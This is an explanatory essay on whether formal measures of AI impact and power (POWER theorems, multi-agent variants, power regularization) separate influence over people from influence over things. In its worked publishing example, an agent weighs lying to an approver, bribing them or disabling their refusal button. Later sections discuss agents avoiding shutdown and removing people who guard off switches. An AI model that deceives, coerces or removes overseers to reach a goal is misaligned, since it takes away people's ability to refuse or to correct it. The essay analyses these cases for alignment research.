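# Distinguishing influence over people from influence over things in definitions of AI impact

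## What is the difference between influencing a person and influencing a thing?

AI safety researchers use the word *impact* for the changes an AI system makes in the world, especially those nobody asked it to make. Some mathematical definitions of impact measure how much the system could achieve from its current situation, while others measure how far it has moved the world from a reference point. Many of these definitions treat the world as one large set of possible situations and count every change of situation alike, whether it happens to a person or a thing. An AI system that moves a crate may then have the same measured impact as one that talks a warehouse manager into moving it. Distinguishing influence over people from influence over things requires a definition that treats these two cases differently.

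The difference is familiar outside mathematics. Someone can move a crate by pushing it, but to influence a manager they have to give the manager something to respond to, such as a request, a reason, a threat or a wage. The manager can still refuse, sometimes for reasons the person asking hadn't thought of.

People notice this difference in infancy. *Early Attention to Animacy* reports that seven-month-olds show surprise when an object moves on its own but not when a person does. In *Cortical Activation to Social and Mechanical Stimuli in the Infant Brain*, Biondi, Hirshkowitz and colleagues (2021) showed infants a puppet stage on which one shape moved another up or down a hill. In one version, the shapes had googly eyes and tufts of hair, and one helped the other up or shoved it back down. In the other, the shapes had black dots instead of eyes and a hook and clasp instead of hair, and one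 towed the other. The colours, shapes and paths matched. The two versions produced different patterns of activity in the right temporal cortex, both at 6 to 9 months and at 11 to 18 months, and those areas did not respond when the shapes moved in step without touching. The groups were small, with 36 infants in the younger one, half of them in the no-contact condition. Since the paths matched, the eyes and the hook must have caused much of the difference, and a mathematical model has no such cues unless its designer adds them.

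Russell (1938), in *Power*, began his classification of power by separating power over people from power over lifeless matter, animals and plants. He then described three ways power can affect an individual person. It may act directly on the body, as when a state imprisons or kills someone. It may work by rewards and punishments, as when an employer gives or withholds a job. Or it may work on opinion, which Russell called propaganda in the broadest sense. He also put the training of habits, such as military drill, under opinion, though he granted that a drilled soldier acts without first forming anything one could call an opinion. The drilled soldier fits awkwardly into the division between people and things, because he is a person trained to respond somewhat as a thing does.

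Political theorists also distinguish *power-to*, the ability to bring about outcomes, from *power-over*, the ability to affect what another agent does or gets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) gives Thomas Hobbes as a classic source for power-to, and Max Weber and Robert Dahl for power-over. On Dahl's account, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. This definition is broad enough to cover both a blackmailer and a doctor whose advice the patient follows.

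Theorists disagree about how power-over relates to power-to. Amy Allen and Steven Lukes treat power-over, the capacity to impose one's will on others, as one kind of power-to. Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg hold that the concepts are fundamentally different and that merging them in one theory is a mistake. If Allen and Lukes are right, a good measure of power-to already includes power-over, which then has to be separated out, but if the concepts are fundamentally different, refining a measure of power-to will never produce a measure of power-over.

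### A mouse on ice

Much of the formal work starts from a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. One example, from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse can choose to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slides the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. The mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise.

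The mouse is the *agent*, the part of the model that chooses. The square it occupies is the *state*, going left and going right are its *actions*, and the 1 is its *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each state. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30, so the best policy is to go right. An MDP is any model with these parts, plus fixed probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. In longer problems the agent adds up its rewards over time, usually multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ<sup>*t*</sup>, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

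If we replace the ice with a person who, one time in four, picks up the mouse and sets it down on the opposite side, every number in the model stays the same. An MDP represents both the person's decision and the slipperiness of the floor as the probability that one state follows another, and nothing in its definition marks which is which. Most of the difficulty in separating influence over people from influence over things starts with this missing distinction.

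### The publishing example

A slightly larger case shows how much can hide in those probabilities. An agent earns reward 1 if a certain file goes public and 0 if it does not. A person has to approve publication. The agent has five routes:

- (a) It changes the publish setting itself, and the person never gets to decide.
- (b) It gives the person a true and relevant reason, say that a client needs the file tonight.
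- (c) It gives the person a false reason, say that the legal department has cleared the file, when nobody there has opened it.
- (d) It offers the person payment.
- (e) It removes the person's option to refuse, for instance by disabling the "no" button so that "yes" is the only answer left.

If all five routes are certain to work, the reward is always 1, and an agent that maximises reward has no reason to prefer one route to another. The problem is worse if some routes are more reliable than others. For example, if the true reason persuades this person 80% of the time and the false one 95% of the time, the expected rewards are 0.8 and 0.95, so the agent does better by lying than by giving the true reason.

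Most people would sort the five cases easily, but by more than one criterion. Changing the setting acts on a thing, as moving a crate does, but it also takes a decision away from someone, which makes it power-over. Disabling the button likewise touches only software but removes a person's choice. (The nearest of Russell's headings is power over the body, as in a prison cell, but it isn't a close match.) Russell's scheme puts both the true reason and the lie under opinion, although hardly anyone would treat them alike. A test based only on whether the agent had touched a person or an object would therefore get several of the five wrong.

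The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* observes that people naturally describe someone who coerces or deceives another as having caused what the other then did, but don't describe weaker kinds of influence this way. Advice seems to be one of the weaker kinds. On that pattern, the lie and the disabled button belong with coercion and deception, and the true reason belongs with advice. How to classify a payment depends on facts about the person who receives it. The same payment is a price if it goes to the owner of the file and a bribe if it goes to an employee whose job is to guard it.

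Many legal theorists also hold that a later deliberate act can break the link between an earlier act and a harm. If someone wrongfully blocks a footpath and forces a walker onto a more dangerous route beside a canal, these theorists attribute the injury to that person if the walker falls in, but to a passer-by if the passer-by throws the walker in. Critics answer that the criteria for such breaks are too vague to settle hard cases, and that a court applying them is really deciding who should bear a loss. If the critics are right, the ordinary sorting of the five routes is partly a moral judgment, and a purely causal test that reproduces it may not exist.

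### What a clean separation would require

A formalism cleanly separates the two kinds of influence if it supplies a test that sorts the five routes the way people do, using only the formalism's states, actions, probabilities and rewards, without the designer labeling any variable as a person.

The ban on labels matters because when the designer writes them by hand, the designer, rather than the mathematics, separates people from things. A theorem about variables marked "person" would still hold if someone gave that mark to a thermostat. Labels can also leave people out. An agent whose rules forbid it to influence "the approver" may try to influence the approver's assistant, whom nobody thought to list.

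It may be possible to identify the person in a model without anyone labelling them in advance. Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when the effects of its actions changed. If the probabilities of finding cheese are swapped and the mouse learns of the swap, it goes left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not adapt when the pipe is widened. In the publishing example, suppose that publishing the file would now expose colleagues' salaries. A person who is told this may well refuse to publish it, while the publish setting flips exactly as it did before.

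This test only partly separates people from things, because it detects agents of any kind. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit also passes. A thermostat fails on its own but passes if its designers are included, since they would have built it differently for a different heater. The test also doesn't distinguish between kinds of influence on the same agent, so it treats giving a person the true reason and telling them the lie alike. Kenton and colleagues remark that humans may be almost perfectly agentic in some contexts and "manipulable like tools" in others. The lie seems to be an example of the latter, because once the person believes that the legal department has cleared the file, their answer no longer depends on whether it has.

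The result of the test also depends on the modeller's choice of variables, as Kenton and colleagues state. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) base a general argument on such choices in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that before calling a system an agent, an observer has to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the source of its actions, what counts as a meaningful goal, and what counts as adapting, because the system itself doesn't settle these questions. They borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick held by a person may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity.

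The approver in the publishing example could easily have a tool that works like the stick, such as a filter they wrote to pass routine files automatically. An agent that rewrites the filter is acting on a thing if the person ends at the approver's body, but it is tampering with a person's judgement if the filter counts as part of the person.

Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument rather than a formal proof. Dependence on a frame of reference doesn't by itself make a concept unusable, since speed depends on one too. But their argument does rule out reading "no labels" as "no choices by the modeller". A more realistic requirement is that the modeller's choices be ones somebody would make for other reasons, before considering manipulation.

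### Why the separation would be useful

Without a test that separates influence over people from influence over things, a designer has to write one rule for every kind of influence. A rule strict enough to stop manipulation might forbid the agent to change what people later decide. That would also rule out useful physical work, which often changes people's decisions. For example, a robot that mends a roof changes whether the owner phones a roofer. The rule would also forbid the agent to change someone's mind by giving them a true reason.

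A rule about resources has the opposite fault. An agent whose money is capped and who can't change the publish setting or press the button can still lie, since a lie takes no money and only a line of text. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes more generally that an AI system can affect the world through a software tool or through a human who acts on its output, and that even a text-only interface gives it indirect influence when people rely on its recommendations.

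Schemes for grading AI agents have the same difficulty. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates an agent's efficacy from E.0 to E.5, based on how much the agent can change its environment and the type of environment. An agent in a "mediated" environment affects the outside world only through human intermediaries, while an agent in a "physical" environment acts on objects directly. At every degree of impact above observation alone, the mediated agent is rated one level lower than the physical agent. For example, an agent with intermediate impact is rated E.3 if it works through people and E.4 if it acts on objects directly.

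This is sensible as a rule of thumb, which is all Kasirzadeh and Gabriel claim it to be. One reason to accept the discount is that a person in the middle can refuse. On that reasoning, the discount should shrink as refusal gets harder, and the lie and the disabled button both make refusal unlikely or impossible.

A person's ability to refuse depends on fairly specific conditions. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of thirty experts in Valencia, lists what a human overseer needs: causal power to intervene, enough access to information to understand the situation, authority to act, and procedures for escalating or contesting a decision. The five routes affect these conditions differently. The changed setting and the disabled button remove causal power. The lie leaves the button working but makes the person's information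 worse, while the true reason improves it. Payment leaves all four conditions in place and acts on the person's motives, which may be why it is the hardest of the five to classify.

### The candidate formalisms

Several families of formal work could supply the missing test, and they come at it from different directions.

Theorems about power-seeking, such as those in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), use a measure called POWER, which is roughly how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions. Impact penalties reduce an agent's reward when it changes the world, or what anyone could achieve in it, more than its task requires. Research on delicate states concerns parts of the world that deliberate influence easily harms, such as a person's political beliefs, and ways to give the agent no incentive to change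 them. Definitions of manipulation are attempts to specify which influences bypass or weaken a person's reasoning.

Measures of human power reward an AI system for how much people can bring about. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes such an objective and lists strategic manipulation of human beliefs among the behaviours that might emerge from it. Permission systems come from computer security, where a program's *permission* covers what it may do directly and its *authority* covers every effect it can cause, including through others. A lock on the publish setting restricts the agent's permission, but publication is still within its authority if it can persuade the person with the key to open the lock.

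## Do power-seeking theorems distinguish people from the rest of the environment?

The best-known theorems about power-seeking model a single agent in a Markov decision process and do not distinguish people from the rest of the environment. They show that most goals favour keeping options open, and they treat an option that depends on a person's cooperation the same as one that depends on a key. Later researchers model the person as a second agent. Their measures can capture whether the person is worse off, but they capture much less about how the person came to decide.

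### The definition of POWER

Turner and colleagues set out to test the idea of *instrumental convergence*, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to want the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. They treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To put a number on it, they start from a state *s*, draw a reward function *R* at random, and calculate the most reward an agent could expect to collect from *s* by following the best possible policy. Call this *V*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*, γ), where γ is the discount on later rewards. POWER is the average of this quantity over the random draws, with two adjustments:

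POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent did nothing to bring about. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent can move in one step to any of *k* final outcomes, where it then stays. Each outcome carries a reward drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The best policy is to go to the outcome with the highest reward and stay there, which earns a discounted total of γ/(1 − γ) times that reward. The fraction in the formula for POWER cancels this factor, so POWER is the expected value of the largest of the *k* rewards. The probability that all *k* fall below some value *x* is *x*<sup>*k*</sup>, so this expected value is the integral of 1 − *x*<sup>*k*</sup> from 0 to 1, which is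 *k*/(*k* + 1).

POWER is 1/2 with one outcome, 2/3 with two, and 3/4 with three. A switched-off agent has a POWER of 1/2 rather than 0 because shutdown is also an outcome, and some reward functions assign it a high reward.

### A key and an obedient person

An agent is in a corridor with an open room at one end and a locked room at the other. Without a key, it can reach one final outcome, so its POWER is 1/2. With a key, it can reach two, and its POWER rises to 2/3. Replacing the key with a person who opens the door whenever the agent asks also gives the agent a POWER of 2/3.

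POWER doesn't distinguish a person who sometimes refuses requests from a lock that jams equally often. Suppose the lock jams one time in four, leaving the agent in the open room. If the door opens with probability *p*, POWER is 1/2 + *p*/6, which is 0.625 when *p* is 0.75. POWER is also 0.625 if the agent must instead ask a person who refuses one request in four.

When an agent asks a person to open a door, the modeller represents everything about that person, including their reasons, their mood and what they would say if asked differently, as a transition probability, the chance that the request leads to an open door. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, the ghosts that chase the player are represented by transition probabilities, just as the walls are.

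In the publishing example, if the state records only whether the file is public or private, there are two final outcomes. An agent with no route to publication has a POWER of 1/2. Any one reliable route raises this to 2/3, and having all five leaves it at 2/3 because they all lead to the same outcome. If the state also records how the file became public, there are six outcomes and the agent's POWER is 6/7. Losing the ability to lie lowers this to 5/6, but so does losing the ability to give the true reason, so the more detailed state still gives the two routes equal weight.

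POWER also assumes that the agent knows the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have the reader choose the winning lottery ticket, though it seems wrong to say that the reader has the power to win. The same problem arises with influence over people. There may be some sentence that would persuade almost anyone to approve almost anything. Under the standard definition, an agent able to say it has the power to bring about every outcome the sentence could produce, even if the agent doesn't know which sentence that is.

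The same paper gives an alternative definition of power that uses the best policy the agent knows instead of the best policy possible. In its example, an agent that knows how to reach three outcomes learns how to reach two more. With uniform rewards, its power rises from 3/4, the average largest of three draws, to 5/6, the average largest of five. This definition is more realistic, but the increase would be the same whether the agent learned what to say to a guard or learned the code for a door.

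### Why most reward functions favour more options

POWER depends on which reward functions the modeller averages over. If every reward function in the distribution rewards only shutdown, shutdown has the highest POWER of any state. Turner and colleagues therefore prove a result that holds for any starting distribution.

In a simple example, an agent can either shut down or continue to a fork, where it chooses outcome A or outcome B. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three outcomes (shutdown, A and B) in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of these assignments, and A or B gets it in the other four, so continuing is optimal in four of the six. The same is true for any three different rewards.

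The general proof replaces outcomes with *visit distributions*. A policy's visit distribution records how much time the agent will spend in each state, counting later visits for less. The set of visit distributions available from a state represents the agent's options there. State B has at least as many options as state A if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every distribution available at A into one available at B. If a reward function makes A worth more than B, swapping its rewards in the same way produces a reward function that makes B worth more than A. Each reward function that makes A worth more therefore has its own counterpart that makes B worth more. So among all the ways of rearranging a reward function's rewards across states, at least as many make B worth more as make A worth more.

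States with more options therefore have at least as much POWER under most rearrangements of any reward distribution. An action that leads to more options also tends to be optimal, if the agent can't reach the same states by another action. Turner and colleagues prove that policies that are optimal for long-run average reward tend not to end up in any given resting state. Shutdown is usually a resting state with no way out, so these policies tend to avoid it.

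An action that leads to more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. In one counterexample, going north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east to 2/3, yet north-east is optimal with probability 2/3. North reaches one more outcome than north-east, but takes longer to reach the two they share.

The name-swapping argument works only if the options match, and in practice people may prevent this. Turner and colleagues note that irregular randomness in an environment can make the matching condition hard to satisfy. A person who agrees to one request 80% of the time and another 65% of the time adds this kind of randomness. But two worn locks that open 80% and 65% of the time would break the symmetry just as much, so a failure to match doesn't show that a person is involved.

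Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they write that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking disempowers others. The theorems could hardly settle this, since an MDP has only one agent.

### Whether an agent would pursue power

Two philosophers have questioned how much follows from these results. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) separates the claim that power would be useful from the claim that an agent would rationally pursue it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow in many ways, but Gallow isn't trying to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. And if power just means the ability to pursue one's ends at no cost, then it is useful by definition, in the same sense that cost-free birthday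 candles are useful.

Defining power as having more options avoids the tautology, but Gallow doubts that more options are always better. They take longer to consider, and having more of them than other people may cause resentment and competition. That second drawback arises only because other people notice and react, so it is one of the few points in this debate where it matters that the environment contains people.

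Gallow then assumes randomly chosen desires and finds three biases that survive: towards leaving less to chance, towards preserving one's present desires, and towards having more choices later. The first has a troubling consequence in the publishing example. Suppose the agent cares only about whether the file ends up public, and it can do nothing, disable the "no" button, or make a request that succeeds 80% of the time. If it wants the file public, disabling the button is best, and if it wants the file private, doing nothing is best, so neither preference makes asking the best choice. The agent avoids relying on the person's decision because that decision is uncertain, just as it would avoid relying on an unreliable switch.

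Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that worries about catastrophe need a much stronger premise than the theorems provide, namely that a wide range of agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. By analogy, money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank. Thorstad reads the theorems as mostly about avoiding shutdown. This would explain why an agent already bent on disempowering people would be hard to stop, but it doesn't show that an agent would try to disempower them.

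Thorstad also objects to the theorem's reliance on counting states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, in which the agent can move freely but which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If agents would in fact go there, designers have an easy fix. If they would not, because a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to where agents will go. The publishing example has the same weakness, since POWER rose from 2/3 to 6/7 only because the modeller kept better records.

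Another objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut down, even though most rearrangements of those values would have it do something else. How much we can learn about the agent from the rearrangements depends on how easily training could have produced them. Turner and colleagues partly accept this objection, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice.

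Thorstad reports Gallow's point that disempowering humans might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. In the corridor example, removing the person who opens the second door lowers the agent's POWER from 2/3 to 1/2. If that person were instead guarding an off switch, removing them might raise the agent's POWER. So the theorems imply a tendency to protect some people and remove others, depending on how each affects the agent's options.

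### Ranking positions by power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, answers Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper with a more general formalism that drops the assumption that agents add up discounted rewards over time. In this formalism, an agent faces a decision tree in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance. Each strategy gives a *lottery*, a probability for each final outcome, and an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

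Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random under three conditions. The draw must not favour any outcome over another, it must not rule out any region of possible utilities, and the agent must almost certainly care about something. The results depend on what "wider" means. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and others too, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position extends the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, a random agent chooses it with probability 1.

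Tarsney also compares positions that offer different outcomes by relabelling the outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues do with states. These comparisons have weaker guarantees, and Dreamland could be a problem for them. It doesn't affect comparisons without relabelling, because an agent that keeps every lottery it had before cannot be worse off, however anyone counts the new ones.

Tarsney partly concedes Gallow's charge of triviality, agreeing that the proofs are fairly elementary but arguing that they have consequences. An agent that gains in every direction will accept some risk or sacrifice to get there, and the results cover survival and free information as special cases. But the conditions are demanding. Most real choices involve giving something up, so one position will rarely include everything that another offers.

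Tarsney proves that no scale that ranks every pair of positions can predict what random agents choose. Suppose there are three outcomes. Position I lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving a 1/2 chance of each of the others. Position J lets it raise the chance of one outcome of its choice to 3/5, leaving a 1/5 chance of each of the others. An agent that values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 expects 1 from I and 4/5 from J. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0 expects 1/2 from I and 3/5 from J. Whether random agents prefer I or J depends on whether they tend to be easy or hard to please, which the three conditions leave open.

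This matters for people because much of a person's power in an institution is the ability to block something, as the approver can by saying no. A persuasive agent has much of its power through making things more likely, and there is no general way to rank the two kinds of power.

The gap closes for an agent that could get nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with near certainty, because agents with almost any goal would favour having it. Tarsney expects the theory to predict much less about agents in today's world, where even the most powerful can't hope for anything close to that and trying to get it is risky.

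Tarsney closes with the example of a group of friends ordering pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any one of them suggested something else, the rest would go along. So each of them has absolute power over the pizza at the same time. Nobody has to give an order or change anybody's mind, because the others' deference is part of each person's circumstances, just as the oven is. One person can have power in this sense without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly competitive when people want different things and won't defer, but leaves open when seeking power means taking it from others.

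### Making the person a second player

Answering that question requires a model with more than one agent. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos 2021), from a project that Turner supervised, proposes one. Each player has a randomly drawn goal and a strategy that assigns an action to each possible goal. A player's POWER is the highest reward it could expect by choosing its own action while the other players keep to their strategies, averaged over the goals it might have.

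Stavrianos introduces the idea with a team project. Your POWER is highest if your teammates ask what you want and always do it, and lowest if they sabotage whatever you want. Obedient people increase POWER here, as they did in the corridor example, but they now have goals and POWER of their own.

The main result concerns *constant-sum* games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. In such a game the players' POWER adds up to at least that total, because each player's POWER is at least the reward it expects. The two sums are equal only at a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone. Any excess comes from a player's mistake. That player could correct it and the opponent could exploit it, so the same reward counts toward both players' POWER. For example, two beginners at chess can both have the power to win, because each could exploit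 the other's mistakes.

The definition separates some of the routes in the publishing example, though oddly. Suppose the agent gets 1 if the file goes public, the person gets 1 if it stays private, and the agent cannot change the publish setting. If the person refuses, the person's POWER is 1 and the agent's is 0. If the agent has disabled the "no" button, the person's POWER is 0 and the agent's is 1. But if the person approves because of the lie about the legal department, the agent's POWER is 1 and the person's is also 1, because the person could still have got what they wanted by refusing, so the sum is 2.

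The definition therefore distinguishes a disabled button from a lie, but only by counting the deceived person as having lost nothing. The sum would also be 2 if the person had pressed the wrong button by accident. It shows that someone is choosing badly given the facts, but not who caused this.

Players in this game have little influence over each other's choices anyway, because they move at the same time and cannot respond to one another. In the discussion beneath Stavrianos's post, Turner mentions the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. One driver can bully the other into swerving by convincing them that he will tear off his own steering wheel. Turner regards this as a real kind of power but puts it out of scope, although it is about the clearest case in the discussion of power over what somebody chooses.

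Scarcity of POWER depends on agents having conflicting rewards, whether or not any of them is human. Two thermostats set to different temperatures in the same room would satisfy the theorem as well as a person and an AI system would. *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* reports that POWER isn't scarce at the other extreme, in games where all players receive the same reward. It also suggests a general link between scarcity and how well agents' goals agree, but this is a hypothesis.

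Turner later added a warning to another copy of Stavrianos's post. Turner argued there that treating reward functions as specifying goals is a misconception, because reward in training mostly adjusts an AI system's internals and need not become the system's goal. The theorems are about perfect maximisers, and the warning makes it less clear how closely any trained system resembles one.

### A human and an AI in a maze

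Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, measured POWER by simulating two agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI system, in a maze of 31 cells on a seven-by-seven grid. They first trained the human agent on many randomly drawn reward functions, alongside an AI that moved at random. Then they froze the human's policies and trained the AI against them. They used this order because they assumed that an AI system learns so much faster than people do that human behavior seems fixed by comparison. Finally, they computed how much reward each agent could expect from every pair of positions. For the human, this was the reward its frozen policies would earn alongside an AI that had learned to do as well as possible.

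The two agents' goals were statistically independent, so they were not designed to conflict. Harris and simonsdsuo then checked whether the positions that gave the human high POWER also gave the AI high POWER. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two agents' POWER always rose and fell together across positions, and −1 would mean that one's always rose as the other's fell.

| Planning horizon | Agents may share a cell | Agents may not share a cell |
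|---|---|---|
| Short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four figures are negative, which Harris and simonsdsuo call instrumental misalignment by default. With a short horizon, for example, the human's POWER was 0.680 when the AI stood in a nearby corridor and 0.653 when it stood at a junction, where it could move in more directions. When the two agents had identical goals, their POWER agreed perfectly.

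Forbidding the agents to share a cell had opposite effects at the two horizons. Short-sighted agents both lost POWER when they stood next to each other, because they got in each other's way, and this shared interest in keeping apart made the correlation less negative. When the agents were far-sighted, the AI's POWER was highest in positions where it would soon be able to trap the human in the dead-end corridor at the maze's upper right, and the human's POWER was low in those same positions. Evidence of this blocking option appeared fairly abruptly once γ went above about 0.9, which surprised the experimenters.

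Blocking the corridor resembles disabling the "no" button, because both remove an option the human would otherwise have. In the games without blocking, the conflict arises instead because Harris and simonsdsuo attached each reward to a pair of positions. Whenever the AI moved, it changed the rewards the human faced, without obstructing or persuading anyone.

The AI could not have persuaded the human. The human's policy responds to the AI's position by fixed rules, and the AI learned those rules well enough that its own POWER hardly depended on where the human was. The human agent adapted during training, but after its policy was frozen it would fail Kenton and colleagues' test for agency, because the policy can no longer change. For the AI, the human has become part of the environment. Both agents also see the true state of the maze, as agents in an MDP do, so neither can hold a false belief,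 and nothing in the maze corresponds to lying.

Harris and simonsdsuo present the results as examples showing that the effect can occur, not as a systematic study. They used uniformly distributed rewards throughout, and in early tests they found that the AI's starting policy, the one the human trained against, affected the results fairly strongly.

### Power over another agent's reward

The measures so far give each agent a total but do not directly define one agent's power over another. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) does. It defines the power of agent *j* over agent *i* as the reward *i* can expect if everyone behaves as usual, minus the reward *i* can expect if *j* takes the most harmful action available for one step and everyone then behaves as usual. This looks more like power-over than anything in Turner and colleagues'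 theorems, because it specifies who has power over whom.

The measure is relative. If everything *j* could do would leave *i* worse off by exactly 10, then *j* has no power over *i*, because *j*'s choice makes no difference. Li and Dennis accept this strange result and remark that definitions of blame run into similar difficulties.

They wanted to train teams that don't depend too heavily on any one member. In one small game, each player can choose a risky action worth 3, which the other player could reduce to 0, or a safe action worth 2, which nobody can reduce. If a player subtracts λ times the other's power from its reward, the risky action is worth 3 − 3λ, so the safe one is better when λ is above 1/3.

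Li and Dennis then used a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which two cooks can each use a distant private pot or a closer shared one. Together they make nine soups if one of them uses the shared pot and eight if neither does, but the other cook might add a wrong ingredient to the shared pot, which nobody can remove. Training with the power penalty lowered the average task reward from 104.9 to 94.4 and the two cooks' exposure to each other from 217 and 204 to 86 and 77. In a more dangerous variant, mixing the wrong ingredients caused an explosion with a penalty of 100,000. Agents trained on task reward alone left each other with average power in the hundreds of thousands, though this varied widely between runs. Agents trained with the power penalty kept it below 140 and earned about a tenth less reward.

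The penalty evidently works as a safeguard against a teammate that fails or turns hostile. However, Li and Dennis limit their definition of power to influence on reward, and an agent can influence a person's choice without influencing their reward, or the reverse. Suppose a manager is choosing between two equally good suppliers, and an AI assistant can determine the manager's pick by listing one first. The assistant controls the choice but by their definition has no power over the manager, who does equally well either way. If the assistant could delete the manager's holiday booking, it would have considerable power over the manager without affecting any decision.

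In the publishing example, suppose the person loses 1 if the file goes public and the agent normally leaves it alone. The agent's power over the person is 1, because it could change the setting itself. Protecting the person from lies would not change this, since the measure uses only the single worst action. If the setting were locked, the measure would count the lie as a 0.95 chance of losing 1, but only if the modeller had already specified how often the person falls for it. Slower kinds of persuasion are even harder to capture, because the definition allows only one hostile step, and Li and Dennis leave longer departures from the agent's normal behaviour to future work.

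All the two-agent models also require the designer to list the players, although a clean separation was supposed to work without such labelling. Even then, the list does not separate influence over people from influence over things, because in the kitchen example one cook's power over the other consists entirely of being able to put a tomato in a pot of onions.

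## Is control over resources already control over people?

Roman lawyers separated *dominium*, an individual's rule over things, from *imperium*, a prince's rule over people. In *Property and Sovereignty*, a lecture to a law school, the philosopher Cohen (1927) argued that the two could not stay separate, because whoever controls what other people need can make them do things.

### Cohen's argument

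Cohen observes that a world without society would contain things but no property rights. A right always holds against somebody, so a property right is a relation between an owner and other people concerning a thing. This is easiest to see with patents, where there is no physical object to possess.

For Cohen, the core of this relation is the right to exclude. The law helps the owner of a plough stop others from using it without consent, but it doesn't guarantee that the owner will be strong enough to use it. Anyone else who needs the plough must therefore get the owner's consent, and the owner can ask for something in return. In Cohen's biblical example, Jacob must serve Laban because Laban alone can decide who gets the daughters and cattle that Jacob wants.

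Money makes a landlord's power over tenants harder to notice. A city tenant pays rent by working for someone else rather than in the landlord's fields, and the landlord then spends the rent on other people's services. Cohen concludes that "dominion over things is also imperium over our fellow human beings." He did not mean this as an argument against private property, since he thought civilised life might need some compulsion.

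Hale (1923), in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, argued that withholding property is a form of coercion. *Are Markets Coercive?* notes that progressive legal scholars and conservatives such as Sohrab Ahmari both use Hale's argument today. The argument relies on the state enforcing owners' right to exclude others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* gives the example of Jennifer, who decides to close her steel factory. If her employees occupy it to keep it running, she can have the police evict them.

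### Five households and a spring

*Hayek's Conception of Freedom* quotes the economist Friedrich Hayek's case of people who settle at an oasis and later find that one person owns the only spring still flowing. Adding numbers to such a case shows when owning a thing becomes control over people.

Suppose an oasis yields ten barrels of water a day and five households need one barrel each. An owner holds some of the barrels. The rest are free, and the households draw lots for them if there are too few. A household that gets no free water can carry a barrel from the next oasis, which takes six hours, so it will do up to six hours of work for the owner in exchange for a barrel.

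| Barrels the owner holds | Free barrels | Households that need the owner | Most work the owner can get per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 10 to 5 | 0 | 0 hours |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 6 hours |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | 18 hours |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 30 hours |

The first five barrels give the owner no influence over anyone, but each additional barrel gives her influence over six hours of someone's time. A measure that only counted her barrels would miss this threshold.

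Her influence can also grow without her doing anything. Say she holds three barrels and the other seven are free, then a drought dries up five of the free ones. Three households now need her, and she can get 18 hours of work a day from them, although she owns no more than before. A better road that cut the trip to the next oasis to two hours would reduce the 18 hours to six. If the next oasis dried up as well, the only limit would be what the households could bear.

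The effect on people's choices depends on how scarce the water is and what else they can do. The owner can have this effect without aiming any act at them. An AI agent that was free to buy water could end up in the same position, even if it followed a strict rule against persuading or deceiving people.

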